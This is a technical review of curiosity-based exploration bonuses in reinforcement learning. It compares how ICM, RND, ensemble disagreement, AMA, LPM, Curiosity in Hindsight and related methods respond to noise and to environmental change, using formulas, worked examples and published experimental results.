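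Other work also suggests that extra exploration helps only under some conditions. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) tested agents that learn a series of tasks and keep an archive of useful policies to return to. Adding a bonus based on visit counts within each episode did not consistently help. The agents still adapted fairly quickly, but the additional behaviours the bonus produced were not necessarily the most useful when an old task returned.

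### Driving in an unseen town

Khanzada and Kwon tested whether curiosity prepares an agent for a new place. Their agents drove in the CARLA driving simulator and received only a simplified image in which colours mark roads, vehicles and other objects. The agents first spent 500,000 steps in one town with a curiosity bonus as their only reward. The bonus came from ICM, RND or ensemble disagreement, a noise-aware method whose bonus is high where several models make different predictions. The researchers then froze all the networks and tested the agents on four routes in the first town and four in a second, with five training runs per method.

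A test drive succeeded only if the agent completed the route without colliding or crossing a lane marking. In two further tests, the agents trained for another 10,000 steps in the first town before the drive, with the curiosity bonus switched off and a reward for either lane following or collision avoidance. The table gives the percentage of successful drives.

| Training | Bonus | First town | Second town | Drop |
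|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity only | Disagreement | 75.7 | 73.2 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity only | ICM | 62.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| Curiosity only | RND | 68.6 | 55.8 | 12.7 |
| With lane following | Disagreement | 97.6 | 93.7 | 3.9 |
| With lane following | ICM | 81.7 | 79.6 | 2.1 |
| With lane following | RND | 95.7 | 95.0 | 0.7 |
| With collision avoidance | Disagreement | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.7 |
| With collision avoidance | ICM | 93.0 | 85.0 | 7.9 |
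| With collision avoidance | RND | 93.6 | 88.8 | 4.8 |

After training with curiosity alone, disagreement had by far the smallest drop. After lane-following training, RND had the smallest drop and the highest success rate in the second town. A small drop does not always mean good driving. ICM's drop after lane-following training was smaller than disagreement's, but ICM succeeded less often in both towns.

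No agent explored the second town. As with Pathak and colleagues' frozen policy in *Super Mario Bros.*, the results concern what the agent had already learned from each bonus. They do not show whether ICM or RND would have led the agent to explore again in the second town, or whether disagreement would have led to more useful exploration there.

The comparison may also favour disagreement for a reason unrelated to noise. Khanzada and Kwon subtracted a running average from the ICM and RND bonuses, which could make them negative, but their formula for the disagreement bonus is a plain variance, which can never be negative. Because a collision or a lane crossing ended the episode, the disagreement agent could always collect more reward by staying on the road, while the other two had no such steady incentive. The disagreement agent may therefore have learned to drive more carefully, which would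 help explain why it also did best in the first town.

ICM and RND also differed from their original versions. All the agents used DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world and trains the policy on experience simulated by that model. ICM and RND both took the model's internal features as input instead of the images. Those features changed as the model learned, so RND no longer had the stable inputs that normally distinguish it from ICM. The features also summarise earlier images and actions, so this version of RND could have reacted to an unfamiliar sequence of events, which the single-frame version cannot do.

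An agent trained only on the task reward, for the same total number of steps, followed lanes perfectly in the first town but succeeded in only 89.0% of drives in the second, a larger drop than with any of the three bonuses. In collision avoidance, its drop of 3.7 points was smaller than the drops for ICM and RND. Whether earlier curiosity made an agent less sensitive to the new town therefore depended on the task as well as the bonus. Khanzada and Kwon describe the evidence as limited to two towns, simplified images and a small set of driving controls.

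### A comparison that is still missing

The most direct question about ICM, RND and noise-aware methods is how much of a changed environment each leads the agent to explore. None of these studies answers it. That would require changing the environment's statistics during learning, keeping all the agents learning, and measuring state coverage afterwards, which no published study appears to have done.

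Several experiments come close. Steinparz and colleagues changed the environment during learning, as did Balloch, but both studies measured reward and did not test AMA, LPM or ensemble disagreement. Khanzada and Kwon included disagreement but froze the agents. Hou and colleagues compared LPM, their own noise-aware method, with ICM, RND and ensembles by how many new states the agents reached. They ran tests with and without noisy TVs, but did not introduce a TV partway through training. *Curiosity-Critic* compares RND with a noise-aware method in a grid where half the cells are noisy from the beginning.

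*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a survey of agents that learn continually, points to a similar gap. It reports that the evidence for intrinsic rewards comes from exploration without a task, from tests that put exploration and later learning in separate stages, or from methods that rely on memories of a single episode. It argues that an agent that never stops learning needs a bonus that stays informative throughout its life, and that learning progress meets this need more directly than novelty does.

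The missing experiment could be simple. Agents using each method would explore a maze until their prediction errors levelled off. In one version, the researchers would then reverse a lever so that it opened a wing the agents had never seen. In the other, they would add a button that showed random pictures, adjusted so that the first jump in error was about as large as in the first version. Counting the distinct places visited over the next million steps would show which methods found the new wing and which stayed at the button.

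## How noise-aware methods work and how they respond to change

The formulas of the noise-aware methods give some idea of how the missing experiment would turn out. All of them aim to reward learnable uncertainty rather than irreducible noise. Caron and colleagues add that a good bonus should fade to zero by itself once the agent understands how its environment works. Several designs come close to this in an unchanging environment, but they behave very differently when a familiar action suddenly has a new outcome.

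### Ensemble disagreement

Ensemble disagreement replaces ICM's single forward model with several. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five. The models start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's transitions. The sampling is with replacement, so a transition may appear twice in one model's sample and be missing from another's. Each model predicts the features of the next observation from the current features $x_t$ and the action $a_t$. The bonus is the variance of the $k$ predictions around their average $\bar{f}$:

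$$r_{int} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f_i(x_t, a_t) - \bar{f}(x_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

If five models predict 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the average is 3 and the bonus, which is the variance of the predictions, is 0.8. The idea comes from active learning, where a program with a limited budget chooses which examples a person should label. An example is likely to be worth labelling if a committee of models disagrees about it.

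When data are scarce, the models make different predictions because they start from different weights and train on different samples. As data accumulate, the predictions converge, even if the outcome is random, because every model learns the same mean. In the coin-toss example from the first section, a model that has averaged $n$ tosses predicts about 0.5, and the variance between such models is about 0.25/n. After 100 tosses the variance is 0.0025, while the squared prediction error is still 0.25.

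This argument assumes that the models average out the noise and stay diverse until they have learned, but both assumptions can fail. Jarrett and colleagues warn that ensembles of larger networks are difficult to train and often converge too early on the same outputs, which would end exploration before the agent had learned much. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite problem, in which some kinds of noise still trapped ensemble agents, apparently because the noise kept producing new observations.

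Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors instead of the variance of their predictions, and it worked significantly worse. Two models that predict −1 and 1 when the truth is 0 have errors of the same size, so that bonus would be zero even though the models disagree.

Ensembles also need more parameters. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disagreement method's dynamics models had 26.47 million, ten times as many as ICM's forward model (2.65 million).

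The formula does not include the actual next observation, so the agent can compute the bonus before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a robot arm's policy directly, by following the gradient of the bonus with respect to the action, instead of by trial and error. The disadvantage is that a surprising outcome cannot affect the bonus until the models have trained on it.

### AMA: subtracting the expected noise

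An aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) uses the prediction error as its bonus, but first subtracts an estimate of the noise. One network with two output layers, or heads, predicts both the next observation and how far the real one is likely to deviate from that prediction. Mavor-Parker and colleagues define the bonus as

$$r_{int} = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{\mu}_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta \sum_j \hat{v}_j$$

where $\hat{\mu}_{t+1}$ is the predicted observation, $\hat{v}_j$ is the predicted variance of its $j$-th value (for example, one pixel) and η is the noise weight. Both heads train on the same loss:

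$$L = \sum_j \left[ \frac{(s_j - \hat{\mu}_j)^2}{\hat{v}_j} + \lambda \log \hat{v}_j \right]$$

Where the network makes large errors, it can reduce the first term by predicting a large variance. The second term penalizes large variances, which discourages the network from predicting them everywhere. For a given average squared error, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals that error divided by λ. If λ and η are both 1, the average bonus is therefore zero once the two heads have converged, even in front of a noisy TV.

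The variance head learns the size of the remaining error, whatever its cause. The earlier version of the AMA paper divides a model's expected error into three parts: noise in the outcome, bias (for example, from a model that is too simple) and variance (from having seen only a limited sample of data). A curious agent should look for the last part, but it can observe only the total. If a process is too complicated for the model, the variance head absorbs the resulting error, which keeps the agent from getting stuck there. But it can also absorb the error from a change that the model has not learned yet.

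The bonus also depends on the settings. For *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2. A noisy transition with a correctly estimated variance of 4 then has an average bonus of 4 − 8 = −4, which gives the agent a reason to avoid noise. In the MiniGrid grid worlds, they set λ to 0.1 because the network tended not to predict noise from such sparse observations. In theory, this makes the predicted variance ten times the squared error. They limited the bonus to between 0 and 1 to compensate for possible overestimates.

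Subtracting estimated noise from prediction error may not remove the noise exactly, and the estimates can be unreliable for observations unlike the training data. After the environment changes, the agent may need estimates for exactly those observations.

### LPM: rewarding improvement

Learning progress monitoring (LPM) is a modern form of Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward improvement instead of error. Hou and colleagues use two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The error model receives the same two inputs and predicts how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made. The bonus is

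$$r_{int} = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t$$

where $g$ is the error model's prediction, also on a logarithmic scale, and $\text{MSE}_t$ is the current dynamics model's mean squared error on the outcome that has just occurred. If the error model expects an error of 0.8 and the actual error is 0.4, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. An improvement from 0.08 to 0.04 gives the same bonus, since only the ratio counts.

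After each action, the agent computes the bonus, stores the transition in a large buffer, and adds the error to a short queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiments. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the buffer and the error model trains on the queue. The queue contains errors from before the latest update, so the error model is always slightly behind the dynamics model. The bonus is zero until the queue first fills.

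A simpler design would keep a copy of the old dynamics model and, for each outcome, subtract the new model's error from the old model's. Hou and colleagues prove that this difference can be negative even when the agent has learned something, because the old model may happen to fit the data better. Comparing the new model's error with the average expected error avoids this problem in their theoretical setting.

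Their main theorem relates the bonus to information gain. Suppose the agent has beliefs about the dynamics model's parameters θ, in the form of a probability distribution. The information gain from a dataset $D$ is the KL divergence between the beliefs after seeing the data and the beliefs before. The theorem states that

$$r_{int} \geq \frac{1}{c} \, \text{IG}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, equal to $n/2$ for $n$ data points with Gaussian errors. If the information gain is zero, the bonus is zero, and under a further condition the reverse also holds.

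A model with a smaller error gives the data a higher probability, so the bonus is 1/c times the difference between the data's log-probability under the best-fitting parameters and its average log-probability under the old beliefs. The first is at least as high as the average log-probability under the new beliefs. The second is no higher than the log of the data's overall probability, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The difference between these two limits is exactly the information gain, so the bonus is at least 1/c times the information gain.

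The theorem assumes independent Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, so it does not cover a change in the noise level. Hou and colleagues say it is difficult to analyse how well their results hold without the Gaussian assumption, and they rely on experiments for non-Gaussian noise. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but although a large gain guarantees a large bonus, the bonus can also be large when the gain is small.

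The algorithm also differs from the theorem in the data it uses to compute the new model's error. The theorem uses data the model has already fitted, which ensures that the bonus is never negative, while the algorithm uses a fresh outcome before training on it. The two errors may be similar in a stable environment, but after a change the error on a fresh outcome can be much larger than expected, which makes the bonus negative.

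Even a perfect measure of information gain would not guarantee the best exploration. Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by how well its experience can substitute for what the agent would have seen under other policies. They construct one simple environment in which maximizing either a particular information-gain reward or certain count-based rewards falls short of the best possible exploration by this standard.

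### Curiosity in Hindsight: explaining the outcome afterwards

In the die game from the first section, a player who bets on six and loses can infer that the die showed something from one to five. Given that fact, the loss was inevitable for anyone who knows the rules. Jarrett and colleagues base their method, Curiosity in Hindsight, on this difference between predicting an outcome and explaining it afterwards. It adds three networks to an existing curiosity method:

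- The generator receives the current state, the action and the actual outcome, and produces a hindsight vector $z$, which should contain only the unpredictable part of the outcome.
- The reconstructor receives the state, the action and $z$, and tries to reproduce the outcome.
- The critic tries to tell which state and action a given $z$ came from.

The bonus has two parts:

$$r_{int} = \frac{1}{w} \, \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}(x_t, a_t, z) \rVert^2 + \log \frac{p(z \mid x_t, a_t)}{p(z)}$$

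The first part is the reconstruction error, and $w$ sets its weight. This error would be useless alone, because the generator could always make it zero by copying the whole outcome into $z$. The second part prevents this by being large when $z$ reveals the state and action, which means that $z$ contains something the agent could have predicted from them. The generator and reconstructor train to make the sum small, while the policy looks for transitions where the sum is still large.

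If a television shows random channels, $z$ can record which channel came up. The reconstructor can then reproduce the picture, and the channel carries no information about the earlier state, so both parts go to zero. ICM's forward model has no such input, so its error remains.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that if $w$ is small enough, the bonus is at least the KL divergence between the real dynamics and the agent's model of them. The bonus therefore stays positive while the model is wrong. It reaches zero when training finds the best parameters, provided the networks can represent the real dynamics.

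The critic only estimates the second part, by comparing the true $z$ with those from other transitions. This estimate is provably never too high on average, and it becomes exact with a perfect critic and unlimited comparisons. With limited comparisons it may be too low, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. With 100 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6, however predictable the information in $z$ is.

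### Two other measures of information

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) uses a model with a hidden variable. One network estimates the variable's distribution from the state and action, and another updates that estimate using the outcome. The bonus is the KL divergence between the updated distribution and the original one. The method needs only one model and computes each bonus without retraining it.

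The bonus is zero if an outcome doesn't change the guess, but random outcomes can still change it. If the hidden variable records which random picture appeared, every picture will change the guess, and the bonus will persist. The training objective discourages this by penalizing the same divergence, but it also rewards accurate reconstruction of the outcome, so the result depends on the balance between the two. In the researchers' test with images of digits, random transitions ended up with about the same bonus as predictable ones.

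Conditional information gain (CIG) extends ensemble disagreement to agents that plan by imagining short sequences of steps. Ordinary disagreement gives full credit to every uncertain step, even if all of them involve the same uncertainty. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, subtract the part that earlier steps in the sequence already cover:

$$r_t = \log \left( K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}_t^\top \tilde{K}^{-1} \mathbf{k}_t \right)$$

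Here $K_{tt}$ is the disagreement at step $t$, σ² is the noise variance, $d$ is the number of features, and the last term measures the overlap with earlier steps. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1, and σ²d is 0.25. The first step's bonus is log 1.25, or 0.22. If the second step involves the same uncertainty, the overlap is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and its bonus is log 0.45, or −0.80. If it involves an unrelated uncertainty, the overlap is 0 and its bonus is also 0.22.

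CIG uses a single noise variance for the whole environment, which it estimates from the ensemble's errors on its training data. A change in one place can therefore affect the bonus elsewhere. If σ²d rises from 0.25 to 1, the bonus for a step with a disagreement of 0.2 falls from 0.59 to 0.18 above the bonus for a fully familiar step. Either noise or a learnable change can cause this rise, because both increase the errors.

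### The dial again

The earlier lever and dial example illustrates how these designs differ after a change. As before, either the dial's mean reading moves from 0 to 3, or the standard deviation of its readings rises from 0.5 to 3. The predictor again moves its forecast 10% of the way to each new reading.

With ensemble disagreement, all five models have learned to forecast about 0 before the shift. The first pull afterward gives a reading near 3 and a squared error of about 9, but the bonus stays almost zero because the models still agree. A bonus can appear only if they then learn at different rates. If all the models trained on every pull, their forecasts would move together and never disagree. Suppose instead that each model has a 50% chance of training on each pull and moves its forecast 20% of the way to the new reading when it does, which keeps the average pace the same as before.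 Ignoring noise, the expected disagreement peaks at about 0.16 after five pulls and then fades.

In the same calculation, noise with a standard deviation of 3 keeps the models' expected disagreement at about 0.42, higher than the peak after the learnable shift, because models that always move 20% of the way to the latest reading never settle on the mean. Disagreement fades only if the models average over more and more readings, as in the coin-toss example, but this also slows their response to change. A model that weights all readings equally and has seen 1,000 around 0 would forecast only about 0.06 after 22 new readings around 3.

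For AMA, suppose η is 1 and the noise estimate moves 10% of the way to each new squared error. Before the change, the estimate is correct at 0.25. For LPM, suppose the error model moves 10% of the way to each new log error. For simplicity, the calculation uses the log of the expected squared error. The table shows the resulting bonuses.

| Updates since the change | AMA, mean moves | AMA, noise rises | LPM, mean moves | LPM, noise rises |
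|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 8.75 | −3.61 | −3.58 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 5.17 | −1.31 | −2.12 |
| 7 | −0.44 | 4.19 | −0.70 | −1.71 |
| 11 | −1.27 | 2.75 | 0.15 | −1.12 |
| 22 | −0.80 | 0.86 | 0.73 | −0.35 |
| 50 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

AMA's bonus jumps after both changes, as ICM's would. But after the learnable shift, it turns negative at the seventh update, when the forecast still has 48% of the shift left to cover. By then the noise estimate has risen to 2.75, eleven times the true noise, because it includes the forecast's own errors. From the first update onward, AMA's bonus is larger for the new noise than for the learnable shift.

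Each update raises the noise estimate by a tenth of the bonus, so the bonuses add up to ten times the overall rise in the estimate. The total is zero after the learnable shift, because the estimate ends where it started, and 87.5 after the rise in noise. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a pull at every step, the totals are about 4 and 80. Setting negative bonuses to zero, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues did in MiniGrid, raises the undiscounted total for the learnable shift to about 25, still far below the total for noise.

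A slower noise estimate would treat less of the learnable shift as noise. If the estimate moved by 1% per update, the bonus would stay positive until the fifteenth update, when only 21% of the shift was left to learn. But the bonus from a rise in noise would then take 69 updates to halve, instead of seven. The real network could also do worse than the example, because its loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance. When that variance is eleven times too high, the gradient that corrects the forecast is only an eleventh as large.

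LPM initially responds in the opposite direction, with a penalty. After the learnable shift, the error model predicts an error of 0.25 but the actual error is 9.25, so the bonus is log(0.25/9.25), or about −3.6. The bonus rises as the error model catches up and the forecast improves, becoming positive at the eleventh update. After a rise in noise, the initial penalty is nearly the same, but the forecast cannot improve, so the bonus only climbs back to zero. If the agent keeps pulling the lever, LPM's bonuses total zero for the learnable shift and about −36 for the noise. LPM therefore ranks the two changes correctly in the long run, while AMA reverses them.

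However, the first few pulls are penalized equally for both changes, so an agent whose policy learns quickly may stop pulling the lever before the bonus turns positive. Discounting makes this more likely because the penalty comes before the reward. A faster error model would shorten the penalty. If it adapted fully after one update, the next pull would already give a bonus of 0.20.

The dynamics model can also keep learning from stored pulls after the agent has stopped making new ones. A later accidental pull might produce a smaller error than the error model predicts. But the queue holds only recent errors, so the lever's errors may have dropped out by then, and the error model's estimate for the lever could be almost anything.

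The response of Curiosity in Hindsight cannot be calculated as exactly, because it depends on how three networks adapt to one another. After the shift, the generator could treat a reading of 3 as the old mean plus unusually large noise, keeping the reconstruction error small. But if only the lever produced such values of $z$, the critic could learn to recognise the lever from them, and the second part of the bonus would rise. That bonus would fade once the reconstructor had learned the new mean and $z$ had returned to normal. A rise in noise at the lever should also produce a temporary bonus, because unusually large values of $z$ would let the critic identify the lever until the networks had adjusted their scale.

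Latent Bayesian surprise should respond immediately to the shift, because the first reading near 3 contradicts the model's prediction. New noise would have the same effect at first. CIG should respond as slowly as ordinary disagreement, because it uses the same kind of ensemble.

### New places and familiar places with new rules

The negative bonus in the dial example seems to conflict with a result Hou and colleagues report from *Montezuma's Revenge*. LPM's bonus gradually faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then spiked at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a part of the game it had never seen.

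The lever and a new room differ in what the error model has already learned. At the lever, the observation and action are familiar and only the outcome is new. The error model was trained on many small errors there and predicts another, so the large error that follows counts as a deterioration. In a new room, the observations are new, so the error model has no past errors from that room and must extrapolate from other rooms.

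Suppose the dynamics model's first error in a new room is 4. If the error model also predicts 4, the first bonus is zero. If training then halves the dynamics model's error while the error model still predicts 4, the bonus rises to 0.69. If the error model instead predicts 0.25, the usual error in familiar rooms, the first bonus is about −2.8, so a new room can also start with a penalty. The spike in *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests either that the error model predicted large errors in new rooms or that the dynamics model improved quickly after the first visits. A curve that covers tens of millions of steps does not show which happened.

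The spike is evidence that LPM's bonus can return after it has faded. But the agent had reached a new place in an unchanged game, so the spike does not show what happens when the rules change in a familiar place. In the maze with the reversed lever, an LPM agent might be rewarded for exploring the newly opened wing but punished for pulling the lever that opens it.

The other methods also respond differently to a new room than to a familiar lever whose effect has changed. The five models of an ensemble have trained on nothing like the new room, so their predictions will probably differ and the bonus can be large on the first visit. At the lever, they all make the same wrong prediction. AMA gives a large first bonus at the lever because its prediction is wrong and its noise estimate there is low. In a new room, its prediction is also likely to be wrong, but its noise estimate is extrapolated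 and may be too high, which would cancel some or all of the bonus.

### Each method against each kind of change

The table below combines these results with the earlier ones for ICM and RND. D marks a response derived from the formulas, and M marks an experimental result. Some experiments measured the bonus itself, and others measured how well the agents explored or adapted. In the noise experiments, noise was present from the start of training, so the results show whether a method can learn to ignore noise, not how it reacts to noise that appears later. None of the methods includes the extrinsic reward in its bonus.

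| Method | Observations look new | Actions have new consequences | The reward rule is new | More noise, independent of the agent | More agent-triggered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Rises unless the features leave out the change (D); helped after colour swaps (M) | Rises, then fades (D); mixed results for adaptation (M) | No direct response (D) | Rises, then mostly fades (D); ignored a fixed patch of static (M) | Stays high (D); trapped agents (M) |
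| RND | Rises, then fades (D); helped after colour swaps (M) | No direct response unless new observations follow (D); often helped adaptation (M) | No direct response (D) | May rise everywhere (D); explored less with random pixels (M) | Depends on how varied the noise is (D); trapped agents in several tests (M) |
| Disagreement | Rises if the models extrapolate differently (D) | Nothing at first, then a small rise (D) | No direct response (D) | Fades if the models average the noise (D); faded with random digits (M) | Fades on the same condition (D); mixed results (M) |
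| AMA | Rises unless the noise estimate is too high (D) | Rises, then turns negative too early (D) | No direct response (D) | Rises, then fades (D); faded with random digits (M) | Rises, then fades (D); mostly avoided traps (M) |
| LPM | First bonus may have either sign, then positive (D); rose in a new part of a game (M) | Negative, then positive (D) | No direct response (D) | Negative, then zero (D); explored well beside a noisy wall (M) | Negative, then zero (D); kept exploring (M) |
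| Curiosity in Hindsight | Rises, then fades (D) | Rises as the critic learns, then fades (D) | No direct response (D) | Temporary rise (D); explored the whole maze (M) | Temporary rise (D); explored the whole maze (M) |
| Latent Bayesian surprise | Rises, then fades (D) | Rises at once, then fades (D) | No direct response (D) | Fades if the hidden variable leaves out the noise (D); faded with random digits (M) | Fades on the same condition (D); kept exploring (M) |
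| CIG | As for disagreement (D) | As for disagreement (D) | No direct response (D) | As for disagreement, with one noise scale for all places (D) | As for disagreement (D); kept exploring (M) |

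## Experiments that add noise

In tests where noise was present throughout training, noise-aware methods usually explored more than ICM and RND. The size of the difference depended on the type of noise, each method's settings and how the researchers measured exploration.

### A television in the corner of the view

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* tested agents in DMLab, a simulator of three-dimensional mazes. The agent received a reward of 10 each time it reached a goal in a randomly generated maze, and then started again from a new place. ICM had trouble even before the researchers added a television. When rewards were rare, the ICM agent learned to keep firing a weapon, which is one of DMLab's standard actions, until it ran out of ammunition.

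Without extrinsic reward, ICM covered much less of the maze than plain PPO, scoring 72 against 191 for the number of places visited. Removing the firing action barely helped, with ICM scoring 87 and PPO 217. The researchers suggest that, without this action, the ICM agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where its view changes most from one step to the next. ICM can therefore get stuck on views that are merely hard to predict.

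The television filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In one version it showed new static at every step, and in four others the picture changed only when the agent used a special action. When the agent always started well away from the goal, the ICM bonus helped without the television, with ICM averaging 11.2 against 8.6 for plain PPO. Adding the television made the bonus slightly harmful, with ICM scoring between 3.8 and 6.0 and plain PPO between 6.1 and 8.7.

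The television also lowered the scores of agents that got no bonus for watching it. In an easier version of the task, constant static cut the score of plain PPO, which has no curiosity bonus, from 27.0 to 11.6. An agent that received its bonus for visiting new coordinates fell from 56.7 to 38.8. The television hid part of the maze and added many irrelevant pixels to the policy network's input. A lower score after adding noise therefore doesn't prove that the noise attracted the agent, and a good test needs an agent without a bonus for comparison.

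### AMA in grid worlds and video games

Mavor-Parker and colleagues included such an agent when they tested AMA in MiniGrid worlds with four or six rooms. One of MiniGrid's actions, "done", served no purpose in these worlds, so they made it replace about half of the next observation with random values. They counted how many different states each agent visited. With this noise, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error explored very poorly, and RND also did badly. AMA and ensemble disagreement explored almost as well as they did without it.

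AMA's success depended on λ, the weight in its loss that penalises large noise estimates. With λ at 0.1, AMA found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. With λ at 1, it found 85 without the noise and only 5 with it. These counts cover one of the 16 copies of the world that ran in parallel. A λ of 1 is preferable in theory, but the researchers found the lower value by experiment. They also tuned other settings in worlds with and without the noise, and nobody can tune a method this way for noise that has not appeared yet.

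In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, curiosity was the agents' only reward, and they had an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. RND and ICM did better than AMA when this action was unavailable, but both got stuck when it was available, and AMA then did best. Ensemble disagreement, which had coped with noise in MiniGrid, also did worse than AMA when the action was available. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs.

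The settings also mattered in *Super Mario Bros.*, though less than in MiniGrid. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased the distance AMA travelled without the noise from 616 to 1,092, but reduced the distance with it from 715 to 451. The setting that performed best without noise was the worst of the five tested when noise was added.

They also returned to *Bank Heist*, where an ICM agent had kept leaving and re-entering mazes while dropping dynamite. When they added AMA's noise estimate to ICM's learned features, the agent no longer got stuck this way. With the standard version of AMA, which predicts pixels, two of the five runs explored well, two explored extremely well, and one stopped exploring.

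### Four versions of one maze

Jarrett and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in the same small maze. The agent could see only a 5 × 5 area around itself and had to get past four moving blocks, each with a marker behind it. They tested BYOL-Explore with and without Curiosity in Hindsight, and they also tested RND. BYOL-Explore, developed by Guo and colleagues, rewards errors in predicting learned features. They ran each combination three times without extrinsic reward.

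| Noise | BYOL-Explore | RND | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four, then lost interest | Reached all four |
| The blocks move at random | Rarely got past the second | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels cover a quarter of frames | Did worse | Did worse | Took slightly longer, then did as well |
| Random pixels appear when the agent chooses to do nothing | Got stuck at once | Did much worse | Did as well as without noise |

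RND's results fit its formula, which gives no bonus for random transitions between familiar observations but keeps giving one for endless new pixels. When the noise appeared in only a quarter of frames, RND could still use the other frames without interference. Those frames no longer protected it when the agent could produce the noise at will.

The researchers then tested Atari games with sticky actions, which make the controls unreliable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with curiosity as the only reward, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately, while the version with hindsight found most of the rooms. It still found about 25% fewer rooms than it did without sticky actions, and its score was about 75% lower. Jarrett and colleagues point out that unreliable controls also make the game harder to play, and changing the bonus can't fix that.

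Hindsight also led to far higher scores in *Bank Heist*, but the score is a doubtful measure of exploration there, since the trapped ICM agent's score had also risen. Hindsight improved the score in most of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, though with only one run per game.

### LPM with random digits and a noisy wall

Hou and colleagues compared LPM with a wider range of methods, starting with a prediction task that involved no actions. A network received a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 and had to predict the next picture. A 0 was always followed by the same picture, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400, and until then it was larger for the random digits, so an agent using AMA could have learned to prefer noise during that time. The test did not include ICM or RND.

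The next test used a three-dimensional maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose the idle action. The agents' only reward was their exploration bonus, and each method had ten runs. LPM visited an average of 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method.

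The paper's account of the version without noise is inconsistent. According to the text, LPM visited the most places in every version. But the caption of the graph puts EDT first without noise, at 1,276.1. (EDT rewards observations that would take many steps to reach from those already seen in the episode.) The text also gives LPM an overall average of 1,347.6. If this is the mean of the three versions, LPM's figure without noise must be

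$$3 \times 1347.6 - 1434.0 - 1340.0 = 1268.8$$

which is about seven places behind EDT. The caption is therefore probably right, but the difference is tiny.

On this reading, LPM visited 13% more places with the noisy wall than without it. Chance could explain this, or a mild attraction to the middle room may have helped, since that room connects the other two.

The text also reports that every other method did significantly worse when noise was present, but the second-best method's average in the two noisy versions was at most 2.8% below its result without noise. LPM led that method by 95.3 places, so the method averaged 1,252.3 across all three versions. Since no method exceeded 1,276.1 without noise, it must have averaged at least 1,240 in the noisy versions. It could have done badly with the photographs only if it did well with the wall.

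### How much coverage the noise cost in MountainCar

MountainCar is a simple control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent observes only the car's position and velocity. Hou and colleagues replaced the usual reward with three reward points in random places. Their noisy version added a second number to the agent's action. Whenever the agent set this number above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers between −1 and 1 instead of its real observation.

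They divided the possible positions and velocities into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training. They ran each method five times. The table includes EME, which bases its bonus on a learned measure of how much observations differ.

| Method | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Points lost | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
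| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 34.9 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 56.7 | 63.6 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 38.5 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 | 19.8 | 60.0 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity (as in ICM) | 90.9 | 12.8 | 78.1 | 85.9 |

LPM comes first and inverse-dynamics curiosity last by every measure of performance under noise, but the order of the other methods depends on the measure. RND lost fewer points than the ensemble, yet the ensemble covered more than twice as much with the noise. EME lost a much larger share of its coverage than RND but finished slightly ahead. A small loss can just mean that a method explored little even without noise. Coverage with noise matters most when choosing a method for an environment with this kind of noise, while the losses are more useful for judging how strongly the noise affected each method.

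With noise, LPM's lead over the ensemble is uncertain. LPM's runs varied widely, and if the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 6.0-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about 6.9. The evidence that LPM lost less than the ensemble when noise was added is stronger, because the two losses differ by 20.7 points, about two and a half times the standard error.

Some of the loss may come from time spent with the car frozen rather than from attraction to noise. An agent that chose the extra number at random would freeze the car on about half of its steps, so even an agent whose bonus ignored the noise would have less time to explore until it learned to keep the number below zero. Hou and colleagues did not report results for an agent without a bonus, so it is unclear how much each method lost for this reason.

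### Why AMA lost more than RND

Noise reduced AMA's coverage by 19.8 points and RND's by 17.5, even though AMA estimates the noise and RND does not. The difference between these losses is far smaller than the variation between runs. The percentage losses, 60.0% for AMA and 38.5% for RND, exaggerate the difference because AMA had less coverage to begin with. AMA was 12.5 points behind RND without noise and 14.8 points behind with it, so most of its deficit existed before the noise was added.

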